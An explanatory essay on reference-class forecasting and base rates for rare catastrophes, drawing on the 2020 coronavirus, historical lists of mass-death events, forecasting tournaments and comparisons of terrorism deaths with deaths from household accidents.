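Roth and Tolbert show that the problem of choosing a class becomes easier when someone makes the same kind of prediction many times. Repetition might seem to make it harder, because if each prediction depends on an arbitrary choice of class, two hospitals could build equally good models of who will need readmission and still disagree about thousands of patients.

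The patients on whom the models disagree also form a reference class, and the hospitals can check what happened to them. Suppose model A gives 1,000 patients a 10% chance of readmission and model B gives the same patients 30%. If 280 of them are readmitted, model A was 18 percentage points too low, and its owners can add 18 points to its predictions for that group. If 200 are readmitted, both models were wrong by 10 points. Whatever the result, the check will show that at least one model was wrong by at least 10 points.

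Each correction also improves accuracy. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Adding 18 points for a tenth of the patients lowers model A's score by 0.1 × 0.18², or about 0.003. The hospitals can then look for the next large disagreement and repeat the procedure. Because the score cannot fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop, and they stop only when large disagreements are rare.

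For two fairly good models, with initial scores of at most 0.1, Roth and Tolbert estimate that the procedure would need about 800 rounds and 34,000 records to make the models agree within 5 points on 95% of cases. These figures are only orders of magnitude because the formulas leave out constant factors. The procedure assumes that future patients come from the same population as the recorded ones.

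Roth and Tolbert's result shows that two well-tested models cannot disagree widely about many people. This is less helpful for an individual patient, because two models can agree that someone has a 28% chance of readmission even though another sensible grouping would give 60%. Roth and Tolbert accept that no amount of data removes this ambiguity for a single person.

A one-off catastrophe resembles the single patient. A pandemic may kill millions, but it is one entry in a list of pandemics. Epidemiologists can learn a great deal from those millions about who is likely to die once infected, because they make that prediction many times. But they have only a handful of events from which to estimate how often such a virus appears or how far it spreads.

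Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of a severe pandemic at 1% and another puts it at 3%. The probability of fifty years passing without one is 0.99^50, or 61%, under the first estimate and 22% under the second. Fifty such years would therefore favour the lower estimate by less than three to one. The hospitals could have corrected their models many times over the same period.

### A new virus in early 2020

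In January 2020, anyone trying to guess how many people the new coronavirus would kill had at least three obvious reference classes.

| Reference class | Deaths in past cases | Suggested toll |
|---|---|---|
| Influenza seasons | 290,000 to 650,000 a year | About half a million |
| Outbreaks of new coronaviruses | SARS, 774; MERS, about 860 | Under 1,000 |
| Influenza pandemics since 1900 | 1918, about 50 million; 1957, 1.1 million; 1968, about 1 million; 2009, about 280,000 | Median 1 million, mean 13 million |

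The WHO later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, more than ten times the toll of two bad influenza seasons and about 19,000 times the toll of SARS. The mean of the four pandemics was close to this estimate, but only by luck, because it depends heavily on the toll used for 1918. Some historians put that toll nearer 17 million, which would lower the mean to about 5 million. Scaling each pandemic's toll up to the world's population in 2020 would raise the mean to about 55 million. The median barely depends on 1918, but it was too low by a factor of 14.

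Coronavirus outbreaks were the narrowest class by biology, since the new virus was a close relative of the one that caused SARS. But the class included only two outbreaks, and authorities had stopped SARS partly because patients were most infectious when they were obviously ill. Influenza seasons offered the most data, but they happen in populations with some immunity, and nobody was immune to the new virus.

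The less obvious defect of the pandemics is that the list includes only outbreaks that spread around the world. Anyone who used it in January was therefore assuming that the virus would escape containment, which was the most important open question, while anyone who used SARS was assuming that it wouldn't. Evidence on this question came by early February, with reports of people passing on the virus before they felt ill. Around 9 February the recorded deaths overtook those from SARS, and after that nobody could reasonably expect a toll under 1,000.

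A forecaster could also have estimated the toll directly. If half of the world's 7.8 billion people caught the virus and 0.5% of those infected died, it would kill about 20 million. That estimate is closer to the actual toll than the figure from any of the three classes except the pandemic mean, but both inputs were very uncertain at the time. A death rate of 0.1% would have given 4 million deaths, and 2% would have given 78 million.

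### The case for the outside view

Calculating from the details of a case is now usually called the inside view, and predicting from the record of similar cases is called the outside view, or reference class forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977) that people rely far too much on the details, even when they have good statistics on similar cases.

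Kahneman and Tversky's main evidence was the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a project will take. A building is finished on time only if nothing goes wrong. Each possible problem seems unlikely, but if there are ten independent problems, each with a 7% chance of occurring, the chance of at least one is 52%. They recommended asking how long similar projects usually take instead of trying to foresee every delay.

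*Inside vs. outside view* takes the standard example, a team designing a school curriculum, from a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The team's members expected to need between eighteen months and two and a half years, but the work took eight years. After they made this estimate, one of them recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years.

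Experiments with students also support this. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes a group of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked, they said they had usually finished such work one day before the deadline, but they had not used that experience to make their prediction.

Kahneman and Tversky proposed that forecasters start from the average of the class and move towards their impression of the case, by an amount that depends on how well such impressions have predicted outcomes in the past. Suppose novels of a certain kind sell 4,000 copies on average, and an editor is impressed enough by a manuscript to expect 24,000. If the correlation between editors' impressions and sales is 0.3, the best estimate is 4,000 + 0.3 × 20,000 = 10,000 copies. With no correlation, it would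 be 4,000.

They also knew that choosing a class is difficult. The editor could use books by the same author, books on the same topic or hardback novels in general. The largest class has the best statistics but is the most mixed, while an author's earlier books may be too few to show how widely sales can vary. One remedy is to predict a different quantity. For example, the percentage cost overruns of a bridge and a computer system are easier to compare than their costs. Similarly, predicting deaths per million people instead of total deaths makes it easier to compare pandemics in different centuries.

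Governments have since adopted the method for large construction projects. Britain was among the first, in 2004. That year, planners expected a tram line in Edinburgh to cost £320 million, including a reserve for surprises. Reviewers who compared it with past projects concluded that £400 million would give an 80% chance of staying within budget. The trams that opened in 2014 cost £628 million in 2004 prices. The route had changed, so this is only a rough test, but the reviewers' estimate was closer than the planners', though still much too low.

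### Reference class tennis

All these successes involve projects or habits with a long record. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky set aside essentially unique problems, such as predicting when someone will find a cure for leukaemia. They wrote that an expert facing such a problem has to rely entirely on the details of the case. The dispute about the outside view is largely over how many problems are like this.

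Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) that an outside view needs past cases that are close to independent draws from the same distribution. He also argued that people tend to choose looser analogies after deciding what they want to conclude. The economist Robin Hanson replied that the research on outside views had set no such condition.

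In his later essay, Yudkowsky named the resulting stalemate "reference class tennis". His example was AI that improves itself. Hanson had grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and extrapolated to an economy that doubles every week or two. A blogger called taw had grouped it with religious and political prophecies of a new world, and put their success rate at zero. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose the origin of life, when anyone expecting things to continue as before would have been badly wrong. Whatever happened, someone could say afterwards that it had obviously belonged to their class.

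Yudkowsky suggests testing whether the new case resembles the past cases about as closely as they resemble one another. A student's next essay easily passes this test when compared with the same student's earlier essays. The coronavirus of 2020 is harder to judge. It was a different type of virus from the four pandemics in the table, which were all influenza. But the death tolls of those four differ by a factor of nearly 200, so almost any pandemic would fit among them by that measure. The test excludes poor analogies, but one still has to decide which similarities matter.

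In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argues that people use the term “outside view” too loosely. He had heard it applied to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class. The evidence from essays and building projects supports using statistics on similar cases, he argues, but people use the same term to lend credibility to methods that nobody has tested in the same way. He recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method. Someone who has to name a reference class will immediately face the question of why they chose it.

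A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, replied that people misuse plenty of good words, that the distinction is still helpful, and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another commenter kept using both terms because looking at patterns differs from looking at mechanisms. For rare disasters, Kokotajlo's advice seems better, because "on the outside view, this is unlikely" sounds like a statistic even when it is only a hunch.

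Hanson answers the charge that forecasters pick convenient categories by saying they should prefer ones that a community of researchers has already found useful. This rule stops people from inventing a class to suit their conclusion, but they can still choose among established scientific categories, such as "coronavirus" and "pandemic" in January 2020.

Forecasting tournaments provide some evidence that people can forecast well even when they are free to choose the reference class. Contestants could have used dozens of classes for any question about an election or a coup, and the best contestants were still accurate. But they answered hundreds of questions and soon learned the results, so they could find out which kinds of class worked. Their situation was more like that of Roth and Tolbert's hospitals than that of someone predicting a catastrophe.

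### Using several classes

If no single class is clearly right, a forecaster can use several. Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, recommends weighting each class by its relevance, combining the results and then adjusting for anything important the classes leave out. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others.

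The adjustment matters because a long record can end for reasons that specialists understand. Muehlhauser's example is the speed of computer processors, which rose for decades and then levelled off around 2004 because the chips used too much power and produced too much heat. A researcher who later reviewed the industry's forecasts for him reported that forecasters had warned of these obstacles years ahead, but found nobody who had firmly predicted the slowdown.

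Suppose a forecaster in January 2020 had given the new coronavirus a 60% chance of being contained, as SARS was (about 800 deaths), a 20% chance of a toll like an influenza season's (about 470,000) and a 20% chance of a toll like a pandemic's (about 13 million). The weighted average is about 2.7 million deaths, and about 97% of it comes from the pandemic class. Moving half of that class's weight to containment would cut the average to 1.4 million, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a debatable judgment about one class.

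The average also leaves out what a health ministry most needs to know. No past case in the table had a toll near 2.7 million. A more useful forecast would give a 60% chance that the outbreak ends with about a thousand deaths, a 20% chance of several hundred thousand, and a 20% chance of a pandemic, for which past tolls ranged from 280,000 to 50 million. A minister who read that might prepare for a pandemic while still thinking one unlikely. The ministry could also see which news should change the weights. For example, reports that people were infectious before they had symptoms should have reduced the weight on SARS.

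ONS's proposal to widen its intervals by trying several reference periods follows the same principle. In both cases the spread can be too narrow. Classes that share most of their members, such as pandemics since 1900 and influenza pandemics since 1889, will give similar estimates, so using both adds little evidence. The spread also covers only the classes someone thought to include. AIDS, which had killed more than 30 million people over about four decades by 2020, is missing from the table because the class was limited to influenza.

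## How often do catastrophes kill a large share of humanity?

A forecaster estimating the chance of another pandemic can start from a list of past pandemics. To estimate the chance that any disaster will kill a large share of humanity, the forecaster needs a list that covers wars, famines and epidemics together, and has to decide what share counts as large. Three attempts to estimate this base rate use very different thresholds: 1% of the world's population, a yearly death rate equal to that of the 1918 influenza, and a million deaths in one year.

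### Eleven catastrophes since 1500

Steinhardt, who studies AI at the University of California, Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He divided each event's death toll by the world's population when the event began. He calls an event a catastrophe if it killed at least 0.1% of humanity, and a "strict" catastrophe if it killed at least 1% and lasted less than a decade. He found 85 catastrophes, 51 of them since 1500, and 17 strict ones, 11 of them since 1500. The table lists the 11 strict catastrophes since 1500, which come from his draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*.

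| Event | Years | Deaths | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% |
| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 41 million | 2.2% |
| Cocoliztli epidemic, Mexico | 1545–1548 | 9 million | 1.7% |
| Deccan famine, India | 1630–1632 | 7 million | 1.4% |
| Famines in east-central China | 1907–1911 | 22 million | 1.3% |
| Smallpox in Mexico | 1519–1520 | 6 million | 1.3% |
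| Bengal famine | 1769–1773 | 10 million | 1.2% |
| Famines in India, China, Brazil and North Africa | 1876–1879 | 17 million | 1.2% |
| Chalisa famine, India | 1783–1784 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| Doji bara famine, India | 1789–1793 | 11 million | 1.2% |
| First World War | 1914–1918 | 20 million | 1.1% |

Eleven events in about 520 years is a rate of 2.1% a year, or roughly two per century. The estimate for the wider definition contains two minor errors. Steinhardt gives 0.11 events a year, but 51 events in 520 years is 0.098 a year, and the list of 51 counts the Taiping Rebellion in China twice, as a war and as a famine.

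The cutoff matters much more. Eight of the eleven events killed between 1.1% and 1.4% of humanity, so raising it from 1% to 1.5% would leave three events and a rate of 0.6% a year. Lowering it slightly would add the Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961. Steinhardt's draft puts the death toll at 29 million, when 1% of the world's population was 29.7 million. Historians' estimates differ by tens of millions, so it is almost arbitrary whether the last strict catastrophe ended in 1945 or 1961.

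The ten-year limit also excludes some of the deadliest episodes in history. The Mongol conquests killed about 9% of the world's population and the European colonisation of the Americas about 5%, according to the draft, but each took around two centuries. The draft's working notes include a rough guess that the worst five years of the Mongol conquests alone killed more than 1% of the world's population. Counting the worst stretch of each long disaster as an event would make the strict list longer.

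### From 1% to 10%

None of the eleven events killed close to 10% of humanity, so Steinhardt extrapolates to estimate the rate of catastrophes that large. He observes that catastrophes killing more than 1% of humanity roughly follow Zipf's law, under which an event ten times as deadly is a tenth as common. The rate for the 1% threshold is 2% a year, so the rate for 10% is 0.2% a year, or about a 5% chance over 25 years.

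The events since 1500 fit this law poorly. With eleven that killed at least 1%, the law predicts five or six that killed at least 2%, but there were only two. The law fits the full list of 17 events, which goes back to 230 BC, better. It predicts 1.7 events above 10%, and the list has two, the Plague of Justinian in 541–549 (15%) and the Black Death in 1346–1353 (27%). The good fit at 10% therefore depends on two plagues whose victims nobody counted at the time.

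Counting events directly, without using the law, gives two in about 2,000 years, or 0.1% a year, which is half the extrapolated rate. Counting only from 1500 gives zero events, but if the true rate were 0.2% a year, 520 years would still pass without such a catastrophe 35% of the time. A common rule of thumb estimates the highest plausible rate by dividing 3 by the number of years without an event, which gives about 0.6% a year here.

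A steeper law would change the answer more than any of this. The notes to Steinhardt's draft include an early guess that only a quarter as many events kill 2% to 4% of humanity as kill 1% to 2%. If so, an event ten times as deadly would be a hundred times rarer, and the rate at 10% would be 0.02% a year instead of 0.2%.

Zipf's law also fits smaller disasters poorly. It predicts 0.2 fast catastrophes a year that kill at least 0.1% of humanity, but Steinhardt counts only 0.08. He suggests that chroniclers may have missed many of the smaller disasters, in which case the law may still hold, along with its estimate of a 0.2% chance each year of a catastrophe that kills at least 10%. He also suggests that death tolls may instead follow a lognormal distribution, whose tail thins out faster, in which case that estimate is probably too high.

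### Epidemics since 1600

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) used many more events in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, because they included small epidemics to learn about large ones. They collected 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. They knew the death toll of 182, another 108 had killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and they knew only the timing and duration of the other 105. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease, and they left out epidemics after 1945 because vaccines and drugs have cut many of them short.

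Their measure is intensity, the deaths per year of an epidemic divided by the world's population. For the 1918 influenza they take 32 million deaths over three years in a population of about 1.86 billion, which makes 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year. They then fitted a curve for the chance *H* that an epidemic, once it has started, reaches at least intensity *i*:

*H*(*i*) = 0.38 × [1 + 1.40 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113]^(−0.71)

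Here 0.38 is the share of epidemics with an intensity above 0.001 per 1,000 people per year, the lowest the curve covers. For large *i*, the exponent almost entirely determines how quickly the probability falls. Doubling the intensity lowers the chance by only 39%, and an epidemic ten times as intense is about a fifth as likely, compared with a tenth under Zipf's law. The curve is therefore strongly fat-tailed, so a few extreme epidemics account for much of the total toll.

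At the intensity of 1918, *H* is about 0.35%. If *n* new epidemics begin in a year, the chance that at least one of them is that bad is 1 − (1 − *H*)^*n*, which is about 1% when *n* is 3. Marani and colleagues assume that the curve stays the same while the number of epidemics changes, and they average the result over twenty-year blocks. They report that the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 varies between 0.27% and 1.9%, and that it was 1.1% around 1918. Their estimate for 2000–2019 is 0.25%, slightly below that range. This is equivalent to one such pandemic every 400 years, with a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years.

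That interval is too narrow because it allows for errors of up to 50% in each past epidemic but assumes no error in the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, for which Marani and colleagues cite tolls from 20 to 100 million. On the same curve, a pandemic that killed at the rate implied by 20 million deaths would occur about once every 290 years, and one at the rate implied by 100 million about once every 900 years.

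The death count makes a similar difference for COVID-19. Marani and colleagues used reported deaths, about 2.5 million a year, and found that an epidemic of that intensity should come once in 59 years. The WHO's estimate of excess deaths is three times as high, and an epidemic that severe should come roughly once in 120 years. Marani and colleagues also used eight times the reported deaths to represent what the virus might have done without lockdowns and contact tracing. This gave once in 209 years, and a 38% chance of at least one such pandemic in a 100-year lifetime.

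### Missing records and changing conditions

Both lists probably miss events from early centuries. Steinhardt finds that catastrophes of every type appear to become more common in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even famines, which better farming should have made rarer. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* uses guesses that the record of wars is 4% complete for 1400, 10% for 1700, 22.5% for 1800 and 90% for 1900. Multiplying the strict list's early counts by ten would be a mistake, though, because a war that killed 1% of the world's population is much harder to overlook than a small one.

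If historical records include big disasters but miss small ones, they make the typical disaster look too deadly. Marani and colleagues acknowledge that early monitoring was patchy but say that their estimates for recent decades are unaffected. Those estimates use a well-recorded count of epidemics in 2000–2019, but they multiply it by the share of epidemics expected to reach a given intensity, which comes from a curve fitted to 1600–1945. Suppose that the small epidemics missing from the record for that earlier period are as numerous as all the epidemics in it. Then the true share of epidemics that reached the intensity of the 1918 pandemic was half of what the curve gives, and we should now expect such a pandemic once in 800 years instead of once in 400.

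The rate may have changed over time, so even perfect records might not give today's rate. By the wider definition, Steinhardt counts nine famines, five major wars and two epidemics in the first half of the twentieth century, and one of each in the second half. By this count, the rate fell from 0.32 catastrophes a year to 0.06. He found no sign in statistical tests that the rate varied between 1500 and 1900, but there were so few events per decade that the tests could easily have missed a real change.

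The absence of strict catastrophes since 1945 could still be luck, since at a rate of 2.1% a year there is an 18% chance of going 81 years without one. But there is good reason to think at least part of the decline will last, because six of the eleven strict catastrophes since 1500 were famines, and the world now grows and stores far more food per person. Without famines, the rate would be about 1% a year. Steinhardt is less confident that the decline in war will last, because he attributes it to American dominance, which may be ending.

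Other changes push the risk up. Marani and colleagues cite evidence that new diseases have been emerging more often as people disturb animal habitats, and calculate that if new epidemics became three times as frequent, a pandemic like that of 1918 would occur once in 127 years. Nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI have never caused a catastrophe by either of Steinhardt's definitions, so a historical rate doesn't account for them. Steinhardt argues that AI resembles past causes of mass death in two ways: it can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and it may be able to coordinate in large groups, as armies do. He adds 10 percentage points for AI to his base rate of 5% for the next 25 years, so two thirds of his 15% forecast comes from judgment about something that has never caused such a catastrophe.

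### A million deaths in a year

In October 2024, seven members of the forecasting group Samotsvety estimated the chance that each of sixteen dangers would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years. A million people are 0.012% of humanity, about an eightieth of Steinhardt's strict cutoff. The group put war at 23%, a natural pandemic at 22%, something not on the list at 21%, AI at 10%, volcanoes at 1% and an asteroid at 0.02%.

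These chances overlap, so they can't be added together. If an army used a biological weapon invented by AI in a third world war, the deaths would count under all three headings. The forecasters' answers about AI ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster estimated a 40% chance that superintelligence would arrive within the decade, with a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it arrived and a 20% chance if it didn't. The combined chance is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%.

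For pandemics, Samotsvety started from a simple count. There had been four in the last 100 years: the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968, HIV/AIDS and COVID-19. To convert a yearly chance *p* into a chance over *n* years, one calculates the chance of escaping every year and subtracts it from 1:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − 0.96^10 = 33.5%

Multiplying a 4% annual chance by 10 gives 40%, which is too high because it counts a decade with two pandemics twice. Multiplication is fine for small chances. Over 25 years, a 0.2% annual chance comes to 5% by multiplication and 4.9% by the formula.

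The count excludes the 1918 influenza only because the pandemic ended in 1920, four years before the period covered begins. The table shows the results of including it and of making other reasonable changes to the count.

| Pandemics counted | Yearly chance | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Four in the last 100 years | 4.0% | 33.5% |
| The same four plus 1918, still divided by 100 years | 5.0% | 40.1% |
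| The same five, in the 107 years from 1918 to 2024 | 4.7% | 38.0% |
| The same five, in the 125 years from 1900 to 2024 | 4.0% | 33.5% |
| Only HIV/AIDS and COVID-19, in 100 years | 2.0% | 18.3% |

The rate in the second row is too high because it includes an extra event but not the years in which it happened. The third row is better, but a window that opens with a disaster still tends to overstate the rate. Starting in 1900 returns the figure to its original value. However, that row leaves out the plague epidemic then under way in India, which probably killed more than a million people in its worst year. With six pandemics, the chance would be 39%.

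The last row uses a literal reading of the question. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 probably killed fewer than a million people in any single year, so they count only if their tolls are scaled up to today's population. Samotsvety did this in a second calculation and found twelve years in the last hundred with enough pandemic deaths. A 12% annual chance would give a 72% chance per decade, but most of those years belonged to the same few pandemics, so it is right to count only the four times that a new run of such years began.

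All of these results are within the range expected from chance. If four events occur in a century, the true rate is probably between 1.1 and 10.2 per century, which gives a 10% to 64% chance of at least one event per decade. The forecasters settled on 22%, lower than most rows in the table, partly because medicine has improved and governments learned something from COVID-19.

The formula also assumes that the yearly chance is known and constant. If a forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, the average is 4%, which the formula converts to a 33.5% chance over ten years. The correct figure is 30.6%, the average of the ten-year chances at each rate (9.6% and 51.6%). It is lower because each year without a catastrophe is evidence for the lower rate. The difference is small over a decade but larger over several decades.

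### Two definitions of a 10% catastrophe

Forecasts for the rest of the century usually concern something much worse than a million deaths. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-range questions, and 89 experts spent four months making and debating forecasts. According to Hadshar, who summarised the results with the institute, a catastrophe in the tournament meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. The questions about single dangers covered deaths due to that danger. For nuclear war, these included deaths from a nuclear winter if the weapons caused it.

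The forecasting website Metaculus has a question that sounds nearly the same. In *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Tamay (2018) asks whether the population will fall by that much in any five-year period. But births and ordinary deaths also change the population. About 0.77% of the world's people die each year, or 3.8% in five years, while births, at around 132 million a year, add about 8%. The population therefore grows by about 4.2% in five normal years, and a catastrophe would have to cancel that growth before the population could fall by 10%.

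| Meaning of a 10% catastrophe | Extra deaths needed in five years | Share of 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills 10% | 820 million | 10% |
| 10% die from any cause, including ordinary ones | About 500 million | About 6% |
| The population falls by 10%, with births unchanged | About 1.2 billion | About 14% |

The middle row uses the literal meaning of "more than 10% of humans die", but no one can have intended that meaning, because most of history would then count as a catastrophe. Around 1950, close to 20 of every 1,000 people died each year, so nearly 10% of humanity died every five years, and the share was higher in earlier centuries.

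The gap between 10% and 14% is also uncertain, because births would probably not hold steady. If a nuclear war or pandemic halved them for five years, the population would fall by 10% after about 10% extra deaths, and the two definitions would nearly coincide. The definitions will also converge as population growth slows. The UN expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s, and once births and deaths balance, it will take 10% extra deaths to shrink it by 10%. A disease that mostly killed frail people would have to kill more than 14% of people to cause the same fall, since some of its victims would have died within the five years anyway. At today's death rates, low birth rates alone could not cause a 10% fall in five years, since the population would shrink by less than 4% even if nobody had a child.

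Neither COVID-19 nor the 1918 influenza came close to killing 10% of humanity or reducing the world's population by 10%. The WHO estimates 14.9 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, or 0.19% of humanity, and the world's population grew throughout the pandemic. The 1918 influenza killed 2.7% of humanity if the toll was 50 million, and 5.4% if it was 100 million. Adding the 20 million deaths from the First World War to the higher estimate still gives a total below 7%. Steinhardt's draft puts the world's population at 1.82 billion in 1914, 1.86 billion in 1918 and 2.01 billion in 1927, so it did not fall by 10% in that period either.

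The Black Death passes both tests. If its deaths were spread evenly over seven years, about 19% of humanity died in any five of them, and the population was growing too slowly to make up for the loss. The Plague of Justinian is a borderline case. It killed about 9% of humanity in five years if the deaths were spread evenly, and more if they were concentrated in a shorter period. Catastrophes as these forecasts define them have therefore happened once or twice in two thousand years.

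### Why do the forecasts differ?

The next table compares the main forecasts with the historical rates. A chance *P* over *n* years is equivalent to a yearly chance of 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*). The historical rates are applied to the same 78 years as the tournament's forecasts, from 2022 to 2100.

| Source | Chance by 2100 | Yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two plagues in 2,000 years | 7.5% | 0.10% |
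| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 9% | 0.12% |
| Steinhardt's extrapolation | 14% | 0.20% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 20% | 0.29% |
| Metaculus, August 2025 | 35% | 0.57% |

The Metaculus forecast of 35% is the median of 398 people's answers, and the range displayed with it runs from 10% to 60%. The median was 30% in a copy of the question from October 2024. It was still 35% in a copy from after October 2025, with 413 forecasters.

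Different definitions cannot explain why the Metaculus forecast is so much higher than the superforecasters', because they should make it lower. The Metaculus question is about a 10% fall in population, which takes more deaths than a catastrophe that kills 10%. With births unchanged, it takes a catastrophe that kills about 14%, and under Zipf's law those are about 70% as common as catastrophes that kill 10%. Matching the definitions should therefore widen the gap, either by lowering the superforecasters' 9% to about 6% or by raising the Metaculus forecast from 35% to 46%.

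Metaculus forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. The site has separate questions about AI, nuclear war, engineered and natural pandemics and other causes, all using the same 10% fall. In September 2023 the forecasts for these causes added up to about 13%, less than half the general question's forecast since 2024. The forecasts for separate causes gave more weight to people with good track records, whereas the 35% is a plain median, and different people answered each question. If different forecasters and weighting can change the total this much, the difference between 9% and 35% is not very informative.

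The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the experts' median was more than twice the superforecasters', even though everyone in the tournament used the same definitions. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' medians for each cause: 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI, 1% for natural pathogens, 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 0.05% for other natural disasters such as asteroids. These add up to about 8%, close to the 9.05% they gave when asked separately about the total. The two groups disagreed most about AI, which the AI experts put at 12%, higher than the superforecasters' total for all causes.

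The 1% estimate for natural pathogens looks low beside the historical record. To kill 10% of humanity in five years, a pandemic would have to kill an average of 20 people per 1,000 each year. Extending Marani and colleagues' curve to that intensity gives a probability of about 0.1% a year, or more than 7% by 2100. That is too high, because many epidemics that intense would end within a year or two, and because the figure is based on diseases that nobody could vaccinate against. But lowering the estimate to 1% is hard to justify without a good deal of confidence in modern medicine.

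Some of the disagreement may come from who took part. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement unusually concerned with such dangers, according to a passage of the tournament report quoted under the announcement. The incentives were also weak. Nobody can yet pay out a bet on 2100, so for distant dates the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of risk, but that could just mean that superforecasters know one another's opinions. The number format may also have affected the forecasts, since it strongly affected the public's answers in a separate survey.

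*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the tournament, reports that neither side had moved the other much after four months of argument. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller project with 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is more than 160 times the second, which is too large a difference for wording to explain.

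By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares these outcomes with the forecasts. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts gave 24.6%. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%.

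This is some reason to discount the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate for AI, which they gave before seeing any of that progress. But faster progress does not necessarily mean greater danger, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both also expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by then at only 0.85%, so a decade without one would be very little evidence about whether 9% or 35% was the better forecast for the century.

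## Is it fair to compare terrorism or pandemics with household accidents?

In public arguments about rare dangers, people seldom use historical rates like these. More often, they compare the danger's yearly death toll with that of a familiar accident. In December 2017, Britain's Royal Statistical Society chose 69 as its International Statistic of the Year. That is the number of Americans killed by lawnmowers in an average year, compared with two killed by immigrant jihadist terrorists. Kim Kardashian had tweeted both figures in response to President Trump's proposed ban on migrants, according to the BBC's *Kim Kardashian's tweet on lawnmower deaths is awarded stat of the year*.

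### The case for the comparison

The figure of two deaths covers only a small class of terrorists, but this was the right class for the argument because a ban on migrants can only prevent attacks by migrants. According to the World Economic Forum's *And the winner of the International Statistic of the Year is* (2018), the same table attributes 14 deaths a year to all terrorists, including American citizens and far-right extremists, which is still a fifth of the lawnmower toll.

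The political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart make a more careful case. Islamist extremists have killed about six people a year in the United States since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Mueller and Stewart's *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018). That is a yearly risk of about one in 50 million. They compare terrorism of all kinds with other hazards, including these:

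| Cause of death in the United States | Period | Deaths a year | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 2014 | 33,736 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Drowning in a bathtub | 2011 | 431 | 1 in 725,000 |
| Accidents with deer | 2012 | 200 | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Terrorism | 1970–2016 | 74 | 1 in 4 million |
| Lightning | 2006–2015 | 31 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Terrorism | 2002–2016 | 8 | 1 in 39 million |

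Mueller and Stewart argue that governments would do more good by spending counterterrorism money on hazards that kill many more people. The United States spends about $115 billion a year on domestic counterterrorism, and they calculate that it would have to save 11,797 lives a year to be worth the money. When they also count indirect losses, such as lost tourism, they put the cost of the 2005 London bombings, which killed 52 people, at about $5 billion, so the American measures would have to prevent 23 such attacks every year.

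They call the bathtub comparison only a "first cut", and the cost-benefit calculation is the stronger argument. A death count alone doesn't show where money would save the most lives, because it may cost more to prevent a death from a large hazard than from a small one.

### Starting the count on 12 September

Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex objected to a Washington Post article which argued that terrorists had killed no more Americans since the September 11 attacks than falling furniture had. He wrote that terrorism kills 5 to 10 Americans a year if the count starts on 12 September 2001, but about 200 a year if it starts two days earlier.

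Mueller and Stewart's data confirm his arithmetic. They give 3,463 deaths from terrorism in the United States from 1970 to 2016, 2,982 of them in 2001.

| Years counted | Deaths from terrorism | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–2000 | 364 | 12 |
| 2002–2016 | 117 | 8 |
| 2001–2016 | 3,099 | 194 |
| 1970–2016 | 3,463 | 74 |

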